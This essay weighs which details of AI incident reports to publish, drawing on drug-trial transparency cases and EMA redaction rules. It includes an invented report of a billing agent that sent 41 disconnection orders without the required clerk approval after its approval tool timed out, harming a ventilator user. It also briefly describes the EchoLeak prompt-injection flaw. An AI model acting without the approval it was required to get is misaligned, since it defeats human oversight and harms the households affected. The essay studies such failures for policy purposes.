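# Which details of AI incident reports should be public and which confidential

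## What an AI incident report contains and who wants it kept secret

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and is sent to an authority or published. Companies that build or run AI systems can write the most detailed reports because they hold the logs. Users, journalists and researchers outside those companies write others. The European Union, California and, from January 2027, New York require some developers to report serious events to a public authority, though they differ on which events count. The authority then holds information that customers of the same product, rival companies, researchers, attackers and the injured person's lawyer want. People disagree about how much of the report any of them should see.

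The model and event in the report below are invented, but the fields follow templates that researchers and international bodies have proposed. The report describes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software. Its "system prompt" is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user types anything.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report type | Initial report from the model's developer, 14 May |
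| Dates | Began 9 May; staff noticed and stopped it on 11 May |
| Model version | Calder 3, release 3.2.1, with the system prompt of 6 May |
| Deployment context | Billing agent at a regional electricity supplier with 210,000 household accounts. It drafts disconnection orders and can send them to the grid operator. Stated limit: a clerk approves every order |
| Existing safeguards | The clerk checks each order against a list of homes with medical equipment |
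| Failure narrative | On 9 May the approval tool stopped responding. The agent requested approval three times for each order, received only time-out messages, and then sent the order anyway. It sent 41 orders in two days. One cut the power to a home ventilator |
| Harm | 41 homes without electricity for up to 30 hours; one person in hospital |
| Severity | Serious |
| Suspected cause | A new line in the system prompt against leaving tasks unfinished (unconfirmed) |
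| Action taken | The supplier withdrew the agent's permission to send orders; the developer restored the old prompt |

Most of the argument about publication concerns the model version, the deployment context and the failure narrative.

The **model version** identifies exactly which model or software release was running, so outsiders can pool incidents that involve the same one. If a bank and a hospital also report agents that acted after a failed approval, and both name release 3.2.1, a reader has grounds to suspect the model and not just the electricity supplier. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) asks for the exact model and system version for this reason, and because investigators need it to re-run the event. A product name is not specific enough, because a system can change while its name stays the same. The paper cites OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on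 25 April 2025, which made the model overly flattering. The following month, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations.

Pooling reports gives a count, but a count alone is weak evidence. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw totals depend on how readily people report incidents, how widely a system is used, and how often it causes harm per use. Four reports about release 3.2.1 might mean only that many companies bought it.

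The **deployment context** describes who was using the system, where, for what purpose, and within what limits. It lets an outsider judge whether the use stayed within those limits. In the invented case, a clerk was supposed to approve every order, but the supplier had made it technically possible for the agent to send orders without approval. If the report left out the deployment context, the incident would look like a fault in the model alone, and readers would have no reason to question the supplier's role.

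The **failure narrative** is the free-text account of what happened, in what order and, where known, why. It is the field where an outsider can look for causes. Ezell and colleagues borrow an example from Kevin Paeth and colleagues in which the same automated vehicle has two accidents with similar harm, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A tick-box form could record both as collisions with the same type of injury and the same technical cause, even though an engineer would need to make a different repair for each.

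### What the existing templates ask for

No standard form exists, and the proposals disagree about which details are essential. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) wrote the template of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They kept 29 of 88 candidate criteria from four existing schemes and made seven mandatory: title, description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The system's name and version are optional. This makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, since a bystander can describe an accident but will rarely know the version. Authorities can make more fields mandatory.

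*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, instead lists what companies would report under a mandatory regime. The list relies on documents that companies already write: a system card and a model card, which summarise how a system and its model work, and a datasheet on the training data. It has no separate field for the version and no single field for an account of what happened.

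*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes a third template. It requires the model's name and version, and has separate boxes for intended and actual use. Reporters describe the system's observable behaviour in one place and suspected causes in another. They can also mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, which suits a first report written three days after the event.

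Ezell and colleagues ask for the most technical detail, because an agent's failure may involve many steps and several tools. They want activity logs, system documentation, and details of each tool the agent used, including its version and what it allowed the agent to do. The incident report would include the exact version, basic tool details and redacted logs. The developer would keep the complete logs and the records of changes between versions, and give them to investigators on request.

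| Template | Model version | Deployment context | Failure narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perset and colleagues (OECD) | Optional | Optional fields for industry, task, autonomy, breadth of deployment and unintended use | Mandatory description |
| Dixon and Frase (CSET) | No separate line; system and model cards instead | Purpose, sector, place, dates, existing safeguards | Spread over harm, mechanism and circumstances |
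| Sidhu and colleagues | Required | Intended use required; further boxes for actual use and configuration | Observed behaviour and suspected causes in separate boxes |
| Ezell and colleagues | Exact model and system version | Tools, their versions and the actions they enable | Redacted logs in the report, full logs for investigators |

Sidhu and colleagues trace such differences to a lack of agreement about what incident reports are for. A report might give enough detail to find a cause, only flag an event that deserves investigation, or provide data for statistics. The choice limits what can be published later, since nobody can release a detail, such as a version number, that the form didn't collect.

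Public information about AI incidents comes mostly from the press. The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors maintain, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news stories automatically. According to Mengesha and colleagues, by mid-2026 the first held 1,460 incidents, and the second held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm. Both over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Dixon and Frase found that such databases usually name the system and the company that deployed it but seldom record the model's properties, evaluation data or training data, because journalists do not have them.

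The gap limits what a reader can learn. In one case that Ezell and colleagues cite, a chatbot made offensive remarks about minority groups, and people classifying the incident from public information attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data. They could not tell whether the skew came from the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

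### Reported is not the same as published

An incident can be reported to an authority without being made public. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list information sharing and information disclosure as separate things that a recipient may do after a report arrives. They treat the reporter's anonymity as another separate matter. A system can publish the whole event and hide who reported it, or record the reporter's name and publish nothing. Current AI law mostly requires reporting but not publication. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act does not require serious-incident reports to be shared with the public, and that the California and New York statutes have no public disclosure requirement. A regulator may therefore have a full account of an event that the public knows about only from the news.

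### The grounds for secrecy

**Trade secrets** come up first in most disputes, and the term is narrower than in everyday use. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Commercially confidential information, which US agencies call "confidential business information", is a wider class that covers any non-public information whose release could harm a company's competitive position. In the invented report, the wording of the system prompt might qualify as a trade secret. The supplier's identity might be commercially confidential, since rivals could learn from it who buys the model. The release number is harder to fit into either category, at least where customers can already see it. The usual remedy is to redact the document, or black out part of it before release, and the fairness of this depends on who decides what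 to black out.

**Security** is a separate objection, and it would apply even if the company had no competitors. A narrative that explains how an attacker tricked an agent can serve as instructions for the next attacker, and a version number shows where to try them. The objection weakens once the developer has repaired the fault. Confidential reports carry a security risk too, because an archive of unrepaired weaknesses is a valuable target for attackers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on security incidents involving agents, and the feedback included warnings about data leaks and attacks on the reporting infrastructure itself.

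**Personal privacy** protects people other than the company. Logs contain users' prompts and sometimes their browsing or account details. Removing names may not be enough, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. In the invented case, a regional supplier, a date in May and a home ventilator could be enough for a neighbour to identify the patient. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest avoiding narrative text to protect privacy. But outsiders need the narrative more than any other field to find causes, so editing it carefully seems better wherever someone has time to do it.

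**Legal liability** gives developers a reason to keep the passages about cause secret. If a developer writes "our new prompt probably did this", an injured person's lawyer can quote it in court. Ezell and colleagues report that companies are unsure how documenting and sharing incident data affects their liability, and that this uncertainty can discourage full reports. Sidhu and colleagues propose a layout that could partly solve this problem, although they do not present it as a solution. It puts observed behaviour and suspected causes in separate boxes, so an authority could publish the behaviour early and hold back the causes until an investigation has confirmed them.

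The last ground is **willingness to report**. Wei and Heim argue that learning from accidents and punishing them are conflicting aims for a reporting system, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They think each aim may need its own system. Publicity could deter reporting as a fine does, and advocates of confidentiality often point to aviation, where the US regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. The argument is strongest where reporting is voluntary. A company legally required to report cannot simply stay silent, though it can still write a lawyerly report with little detail.

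### The grounds for openness

One argument for publication is that companies usually investigate themselves, so outsiders need to be able to check their work. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers may not use the best methods of causal analysis and have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Their main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft repaired the flaw after researchers reported it. The public notices describe what happened but omit the details that would show how and why the assistant complied, so outsiders cannot judge whether the repair was adequate.

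**Warning users** requires less detail and more speed. Another electricity supplier running release 3.2.1 would want the version and one sentence about the failed approvals within days, but would not need the system prompt. The strongest reason to treat the model version differently from the other fields is that a warning is of little use unless users can tell which product it concerns.

Openness also helps hold **companies and regulators to account**. A regulator may misread a report, lack the staff to follow it up, or prefer to avoid a dispute with a large company. Ezell and colleagues warn that the few bodies with full access may lack the technical expertise for in-depth analysis, and that there are too few ways to turn private findings into public accountability. They suggest releasing some incident data or regularly reporting trends to oversight bodies. A trend report would show whether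 incidents are rising, but it would not let anyone check how the regulator handled a particular incident.

### Tiered access

Several proposals try to satisfy both sides through tiered access, which gives different readers different amounts of the same record. A regulator might see everything, a vetted researcher the logs without personal data, and the public a summary. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has published a plan for a national reporting hub in which only government agencies could see sensitive system specifications, while the public could see some of the data, often in less detail. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for public release, for reproducing an incident and for use in court.

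Dividing a report into public and confidential tiers still leaves someone to decide which tier each sentence belongs in. If nobody checks a company's decisions, it can move anything embarrassing into a confidential tier by calling it a trade secret. The public tier can also shrink until it contains no more than newspapers have already reported.

Drug regulation is a useful comparison because regulators there have had the same argument, and some of them changed their minds. A company seeking approval for a medicine submits a clinical study report for each trial, a full account that often runs to thousands of pages. For decades regulators kept these reports confidential, while doctors and patients relied on summaries and journal articles. When some regulators began publishing the reports, outsiders could compare them with the summaries and articles, and could check whether publication caused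 the commercial harm that companies had predicted. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a trial report describes a planned experiment on a fixed product, while an incident report describes an accident with software that may change within a week. But some of the reasons for secrecy are the same, and so are the questions to ask about each case: what the company or regulator withheld, for what reason, who checked that reason, and what happened when the material came out.

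## Tamiflu and paroxetine: what full trial reports showed

In a drug trial, doctors fill in a case report form for every patient. The company running the trial condenses these forms into a clinical study report, and a journal article of a few pages may follow.

The clinical study report contains much that a journal article leaves out, including the protocol (the plan written before the trial) and any later amendments. The protocol names the outcomes by which the company will judge the drug, so a reader can check whether the company switched to others afterwards. The report also has full results tables, lists of each patient's adverse events (any unwelcome symptom or illness during the trial, whatever its cause), and short narratives about patients who suffered serious events or left the trial because of an adverse event. These narratives are the nearest equivalent to the failure narrative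 in an AI incident report. In a sample of 78 clinical study reports, the median was about 450 pages of text and main tables, plus another 550 pages of listings (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013, *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes*).

### Tamiflu

Oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, is an influenza drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1999, and governments later bought it in bulk in case of a pandemic. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth before the H1N1 outbreak of 2009. England spent £424 million on it between 2006 and 2013, according to Torjesen (2014), in *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors*. Officials expected the drug to prevent complications such as pneumonia and keep people out of hospital.

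*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most of these expectations to a single 2003 article that pooled ten trials run by Roche. The FDA knew of the same trials and had access to detailed data, but it reached a different conclusion. It required the label to state that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications, and cited Roche for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. Other parts of the US government relied on the published article, and the FDA never challenged the health department for making bolder claims than the label allowed.

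Doshi and his co-authors belonged to a team from the Cochrane Collaboration, a network of researchers who pool the evidence on medical treatments. In December 2009, after the team questioned the claim about complications, Roche publicly promised "full study reports" on the ten trials within days. It then supplied about 3,200 pages, but these were only parts of the reports. Over the next year and a half it gave a series of reasons for withholding the rest.

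| Date | Roche's reason | The reviewers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Another team was starting a similar analysis | That need not stop Roche from sharing the same data twice |
| December 2009 | The reviewers would not sign a confidentiality agreement | The agreement would have kept the data secret, and even its own existence |
| August 2010 | Patient confidentiality, data exclusivity and intellectual property | Roche could anonymise patients, and these concerns hardly apply to a trial protocol |
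| August 2010 | Some reviewers lacked independence | Roche never replied directly when asked for specifics |
| April 2011 | Reviewing detailed data is the job of regulators | Independent researchers also weigh benefits against risks, and need the same details |

Roche alone judged these reasons, but the reviewers could test two of them indirectly. In 2011 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, gave the reviewers tens of thousands of pages under its freedom-of-information rules, with few redactions. Doshi and colleagues found nothing commercially sensitive in those pages. The reviewers were hardly neutral by then, but Roche had offered no details to counter their judgement. The EMA also lacked the full reports of at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them, which weakened the argument that regulators were already checking the data.

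Even the incomplete reports changed the reviewers' view of the drug. They learned, for example, that patients had suffered serious adverse events in trials whose published articles mentioned none. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which makes a similar drug, zanamivir (Relenza), handed over its reports in early 2013, and Roche had done the same by September. According to Torjesen, the whole effort, in which the medical journal *The BMJ* took part, lasted four and a half years.

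For *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) obtained 107 clinical study reports on oseltamivir (Tamiflu) and zanamivir. They analysed 46 trials, including 20 of oseltamivir with 9,623 participants. In adults with flu symptoms, oseltamivir shortened the average time to first relief by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions, although the margin of error allowed for an increase or decrease of almost one admission per hundred patients.

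Without the detail in the full trial reports, readers would have had no reason to doubt the pooled finding that Tamiflu prevented one case of pneumonia for every hundred adults treated. Those cases were unverified, and in the five trials whose forms asked for more diagnostic detail, the drug made no significant difference. None of the treatment trials reported on pneumonia confirmed by X-ray.

Jefferson and colleagues estimated that the drug caused one extra case of nausea for every 28 adults treated and one extra case of vomiting for every 22. Among people who took it to prevent flu, about three fewer in every hundred developed flu symptoms, but headaches and psychiatric events were slightly more common.

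Roche rejected the review's conclusions and called its methods "often unclear and inappropriate". The virologist Wendy Barclay, quoted in Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*, objected that most of the trials tested healthy adults in years of mild flu, so they could have missed a benefit for vulnerable patients or in a severe outbreak. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Infectious Diseases Society of America also disagreed with the review, according to *Neuraminidase Inhibitor Therapy of Influenza Virus Infections*.

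*Tamiflu and Relenza for treatment and prevention of influenza*, a Science Media Centre appraisal by volunteer statisticians, found the main claims broadly justified but the evidence for psychiatric and kidney harms weak. It also cautioned that a lack of good evidence for a benefit does not prove there is none. Serious complications are rare, so even 20 trials may include too few to detect a benefit. A 2016 review, *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, reports that observational studies consistently suggest fewer deaths among severely ill patients who took the drug, and recommends stockpiling it for severe cases. Observational studies can mislead, however, because doctors choose whom to treat.

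Carl Heneghan, one of the Cochrane reviewers, told reporters that England's money had been "thrown down the drain". That goes further than the review does, since a government might reasonably buy a drug whose benefits are uncertain as insurance. The released reports showed that the trials behind the purchases could not support the claims officials had repeated for years, but they did not settle whether Tamiflu saves lives.

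### Study 329

The second case is paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. SmithKline Beecham, later part of GSK, ran Study 329 at 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada from 1994 to 1998. The researchers randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine (93 patients), the older antidepressant imipramine (95) or placebo (87). In 2001 Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in a journal of child psychiatry and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective.

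According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company drafted the article from a summary of the clinical study report. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) notes that the article's authors have denied it was ghostwritten.

In 2013 Doshi and other researchers asked drug companies to correct their misreported trials, and invited independent teams to do so where the companies declined. GSK gave no sign that it would correct Study 329, and defended the article as reflecting the authors' "honestly-held views". Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) therefore reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol in *Restoring Study 329*.

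On the protocol's main measure, a depression scale from 0 to 52, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo. The difference was not statistically significant and was well short of the 4 points the company had set in advance as large enough to matter to patients. Paroxetine did no better than placebo on any other outcome in the protocol.

These efficacy results matched the company's own clinical study report. The 2001 article looked favourable because of the outcomes it presented. The protocol named eight outcomes, the clinical study report included comparisons on 28, and the article listed eight, four of which were not in the protocol. Only those four had significant results. According to the company's report, they came from an analysis plan drawn up before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug, but Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan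 and never received it. A summary can therefore mislead even when every efficacy figure in it is correct, and readers need the protocol to notice.

The company's way of classifying harms made them harder to see. Doctors describe an adverse event in their own words, and the company then assigns it a standard term to count similar events together. SmithKline Beecham used its own dictionary of terms, in which suicidal thoughts and acts mostly became "emotional lability", a phrase that suggests mood swings. The reanalysis team recoded the doctors' original descriptions using the dictionary that is now standard, without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

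| Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The reanalysis also counted events that happened while patients were coming off the drug, which accounts for part of the increase. But the 2001 article gave a lower number than the company's own report, so its reporting of harms had a problem with the count as well as the wording.

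Other choices made paroxetine look safer. The article listed only adverse events that affected at least 5% of patients, so a problem that doctors recorded as agitation in some patients and as nervousness or anxiety in others could be left out of the table. It also combined psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group and blurred the difference between paroxetine and placebo.

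The same thing could happen in a public database of AI incidents. In the invented case of the electricity supplier, the developer could file all 41 disconnections under "approval tool time-out". The label would be accurate, but most readers would blame the approval tool. They would need the failure narrative to learn that the agent went ahead without permission.

The clinical study report was enough to check whether paroxetine worked, but the team needed the original case report forms to check the harms fully. GSK provided about 77,000 pages of them through a remote computer system that displayed one page at a time and did not allow printing. Reading the forms of 93 patients, about a third of the total, took roughly a thousand hours, and at least 1,000 pages were missing. Restricted access can therefore fulfill a promise to share records and still make reviewing them barely feasible. The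 team found 23 adverse events in the paroxetine group that the company had not copied into its report, an undercount of 14%. The undercount for placebo was 13%, so copying errors alone do little to explain why the drug had looked safe.

The reanalysis warrants caution. One author had been an expert witness against GSK in cases over paroxetine, and another had been paid by a law firm to analyse documents for a class action over Study 329. The team acknowledged that others might classify three of the suicidal cases differently, and it ran no statistical tests on the harms. The efficacy finding is secure because it agrees with the company's own figures. The exact number of suicidal events is less certain, though all three counts are much higher for paroxetine than for placebo.

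Legal action produced some of this openness. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 for allegedly suppressing and misreporting trial data, as *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts. As part of a lawsuit that year, GSK agreed to post details of all its trials online. In 2012 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents.

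The 2001 article is still in print. By October 2025 other publications had cited it 451 times, some approvingly. The journal attached its first warning, an "expression of concern", in September 2025, ten years after the reanalysis and shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, and the journal's own review was still open in April, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). Publishing the underlying record let outsiders show what was wrong with the summary but did not oblige anyone to correct it.

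### How much the public versions leave out

Researchers reopened Tamiflu and Study 329 because they already had doubts about them, so these two cases cannot show how often summaries mislead in general. Wieseler and colleagues came closer to measuring this. The team, based mainly at the German institute that assesses treatments for the country's public health insurance, had full clinical study reports for 101 trials, mostly of drugs for depression and diabetes. They listed the outcomes that matter to patients in each trial, 1,080 in all, and checked whether each source gave complete results, meaning enough numbers for another researcher to combine the result with those of other trials.

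| Outcomes with complete results | Clinical study reports | Journal articles and trial registries combined |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 86% | 39% |
| Deaths | 100% | 53% |
| Symptoms | 78% | 30% |
| Quality of life | 57% | 20% |
| Serious adverse events | 88% | 51% |
| Adverse events of special interest for the condition | 84% | 27% |

Fifteen of the 101 trials had no public account, but excluding them narrows the gap only slightly, to 87% against 45%. Most of the missing information was therefore about trials that companies had made public in some form. Requiring a published summary of every trial would not have supplied that information, and a similar rule for AI incidents would probably leave the same kind of gap.

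The sample was not random, because companies supplied the reports voluntarily, and the institute did not receive full reports for 62% of the trials in its assessments. The authors could not say whether those trials would have changed the result. They also did not test how often the extra information would alter a verdict on a drug, so the 47-point gap measures missing data and is weak evidence of how many doctors were misled. The reports date from 1989 to 2010, and trial registries may have improved since then. Still, *Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines*, a later comparison of the same kinds of source, cites a count showing that 32% of studies on the main US registry had no results posted.

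### Who reads the released reports

Few reviewers use trial documents from regulators or companies. In 2012 Doshi and colleagues knew of only three other independent groups that had based a review mainly on regulatory documents. The EMA has since begun publishing clinical study reports as a matter of policy. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, a study of how useful those reports are to academics, describes a 2016 survey of people who had recently written Cochrane reviews. Only 10% had used or requested documents from regulators or companies, and 85% had never considered it. Only 156 of the 7,181 people invited replied, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, so the true share of users may be lower.

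Most respondents who had experience with such documents thought reviews should use them. Two-thirds of those who had included the reports in their reviews mentioned obstacles, such as being unable to download or print files, or lacking the skills to interpret them. Length is also an obstacle. *Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency*, a review of drugs that stimulate the production of red blood cells, used 52,287 pages of EMA documents on 17 trials. Two of the trials had never appeared in a journal. None of the documents included completed case report forms, the records that the Study 329 team had needed to check harms.

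In November 2026 the physician Kennedy, working alone, described in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* spending more than 200 hours on FDA papers, trial documents and legal filings about the antidepressant. The FDA had judged the drug's key trial negative, while a leading psychiatry journal had presented it as positive. The journal has since printed Kennedy's letter about the discrepancy.

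A small readership is a weak reason to keep a record secret, because a few specialists can pass on what they find to everyone else. After the Tamiflu review, England's body for treatment guidelines said it would reconsider its advice on the drug, and family doctors could benefit from that without reading any of the 160,000 pages. But publishing the full record of an AI incident would achieve little unless someone had the time and skill to read it. Most people would still depend on a summary, and the full record would help them mainly by letting others check that summary.

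## How the European Medicines Agency publishes trial reports and limits redaction

Some of the documents behind the Tamiflu review came from the EMA, which had recently stopped treating trial reports as confidential. The agency now publishes these reports routinely, and a company that wants to black out a passage on commercial grounds must first justify it. The EMA has counted how often those justifications succeed, which gives some indication of how much of a technical record needs to stay secret.

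### From refusal to routine publication

In 2007 Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre, asked the EMA for trial reports and protocols on two anti-obesity drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. The agency refused, mainly because it thought release would harm the manufacturers' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. During the dispute, rimonabant left the European market because of its psychiatric side effects, but the EMA continued to withhold its trial reports on commercial grounds.

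The Ombudsman inspected the reports and found no commercially confidential information in them. In 2010 the Ombudsman concluded that the refusal was maladministration, and the EMA agreed to release the documents. The Ombudsman cannot force an agency to comply, but the EMA would have found it hard to defend its claim of confidentiality after an outsider had read the files and disagreed.

The researchers' request relied on Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law, which gives EU citizens and residents a right to see documents held by EU institutions. These could in principle include AI incident reports. An institution can refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. Mondaq's *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU* explains that the EU's medicines law applies the regulation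 to the EMA's files, and that the agency has chosen to interpret the right of access very widely. It set this out in Policy 0043, adopted on 30 November 2010, under which anyone could request a trial report.

In 2013, two drug companies sued to stop the EMA from releasing documents under the policy, AbbVie over reports on its arthritis drug Humira and InterMune over documents on its lung disease drug Esbriet. The president of the EU's General Court temporarily barred the releases. Later that year the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set those orders aside and sent the matter back. AbbVie withdrew its case in 2014 after the EMA accepted a partly redacted version, and InterMune's case also ended without a judgment, so the courts had still not settled what a company must prove to keep a report secret.

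Meanwhile the EMA was drafting Policy 0070, under which it would publish trial reports without being asked. The draft would have let readers view documents on screen but not download, print or photograph them, a problem similar to the one the Study 329 team had with GSK's one-page-at-a-time viewer. The German institute where most of Wieseler's team worked objected that these limits would make scientific analysis impossible, according to GaBI Online's *EMA changes transparency plans to increase access to data* (2014). In June 2014 the EMA's management board agreed to let people download, save and print the reports for academic and non-commercial research.

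The board adopted the policy on 2 October 2014. It covered only new applications submitted from January 2015, so readers still had to request reports on older drugs. The EMA published the first files, on a cancer drug and a gout drug, on 20 October 2016. It now both publishes reports and grants access on request, and its *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* give figures for both.

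| | Access on request (Policy 0043) | Routine publication (Policy 0070) |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Someone asks for a document | The EMA finishes assessing an application, or the company withdraws it |
| Documents | Those the agency holds, old or new | Trial reports and summaries from applications covered by the policy |
| Who receives them | The person who asked | Anyone who logs in to the website |
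| Pages released in 2025 | 207,730 | 2,439,274 |

### How the agency decides on a redaction

The company first sends the EMA a copy of each report, highlighting the passages it wants to redact. For each report in which it wants to redact commercial information, it also fills in a justification table. According to the EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2018), the company uses this table to give the page and section of each passage, quote the exact words and explain how releasing them would harm it. The agency then writes its decision and reasons in the last two columns.

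The company must keep its proposed redactions as small as possible. The EMA discourages blacking out a whole page or table if only a few words or figures are sensitive. For example, the company might be able to hide the number in a dose of 2.5 mL/kg but not the unit.

The EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2023) sets out a timetable of up to 84 days. The agency checks by day 10 that the package is complete and gives its decision on the commercial redactions by day 47. The company has until day 54 to agree or disagree, and must send the final version by day 74. If the company does not answer a request for clarification, the agency rejects the redaction.

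A company that still disagrees can ask the EU courts to block publication of the disputed passages. Meanwhile, the agency publishes the report with those passages blacked out, and replaces it once the court has ruled on that request, according to the EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025). The dispute therefore need not delay the rest of the report. An AI regulator could likewise publish the AI system's version and a short account of an incident while the developer contested the release of its system prompt's wording.

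The EMA does not publish its decisions on individual redactions, which is a weakness. Readers can see that something is missing, but not why the company wanted it removed or why the agency agreed. The agency can't publish the full justification table because it contains the redacted words, but it could publish the reasons without them.

### What counts as commercially confidential

The EMA treats non-public information as commercially confidential if its release "may undermine the legitimate economic interest" of the company. The agency assumes that most clinical information in a trial report does not meet this definition, and the company has to show otherwise. The agency rejects proposed redactions for five reasons, and its *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) shows how often it used each one in the first year.

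| Reason for rejection | When it applies | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | The information is on a company website, in a trial registry or journal, or on another regulator's website | 172 |
| Common knowledge | The text follows textbooks, guidelines or standard practice and contains nothing innovative | 61 |
| Public interest | Readers need it to understand the trial, the drug's effects or the regulator's decision | 57 |
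| Insufficient justification | The company does not show how releasing this information would harm it | 216 |
| Irrelevant justification | The company's reason does not match the text it wants to hide | 50 |

These figures add up to more than the 345 rejected proposals because the agency could give several reasons for rejecting one. It found that half of the 345 covered information that was already public, so companies had evidently not checked their own websites and trial registries carefully before claiming that something was confidential.

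The broad public-interest category includes the trial protocol and its amendments, the outcomes the company planned to measure, the statistical methods and the reasons for the number of patients. It also includes audit results, adverse reactions and the narratives describing them. The agency considers these details necessary for understanding the report. The Study 329 team needed much the same details to find out what had gone wrong.

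The EMA gives eleven examples of justifications for redaction that it considers insufficient. In one, a company worries that readers could take information out of context and form "a misleading image of the safety profile of the product", but it names no commercial harm. An AI developer could make the same argument about almost any account of a failure.

Another company objects to releasing its analytical methods because they took a lot of time and money to develop, but that does not show what a competitor could gain from reading about them. A third company wants to hide safety information because it does not appear in the drug's official product information. If anything, that makes publication more useful, since doctors cannot find the information there.

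A company can justify a redaction with a more specific argument. To hide plans to test a drug for another disease, it must describe the ongoing programme and explain which words would reveal it. To protect a laboratory test, it must identify the test and say which part of it is confidential. The EMA's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025) lists only minor changes to the chapter on commercial confidentiality, such as updated links and one fewer column in the justification table, so these rules have been fairly stable.

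The same rules would probably protect little of the electricity supplier's incident report. The release number would count as already public if customers could see it, and the clerk's approval would fall under the public-interest category. The developer might be able to black out the exact wording of the system prompt if it explained what a rival could copy, but it would struggle to justify removing a plain statement that a new instruction discouraged the agent from leaving tasks unfinished.

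### How much companies managed to hide

In its first year of publication, the EMA released files from 54 applications covering 50 medicines. Companies proposed commercial redactions in about half of the applications, and the agency accepted at least one in about a third.

| First year | Published | With proposed commercial redactions | With accepted commercial redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 54 | 28 | 19 |
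| Documents | 3,279 | 145 | 48 |
| Pages | 1,308,244 | Not given | 134 (0.01%) |

Companies proposed 454 redactions, and the agency accepted 109 of them, or 24%. This acceptance rate is a better measure of the agency's scrutiny than the 0.01% figure, because trial reports contain thousands of pages of tables that no company would try to hide. Companies would probably have hidden about four times as many items if they had made the final decision.

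The most common problem with rejected redaction proposals was a poor explanation, which does not prove bad faith. Some companies may have had a real secret but failed to describe it properly, and the companies were also new to the process.

Most of the accepted redactions had little to do with whether the drug worked. The largest group, 39 of the 109, concerned the exact composition of the product. Another 24 covered detailed laboratory methods, 18 future development plans and 11 contracts with suppliers. Two concerned how many people in each country had taken the drug after it went on sale, which could matter to a reader estimating how common a side effect is.

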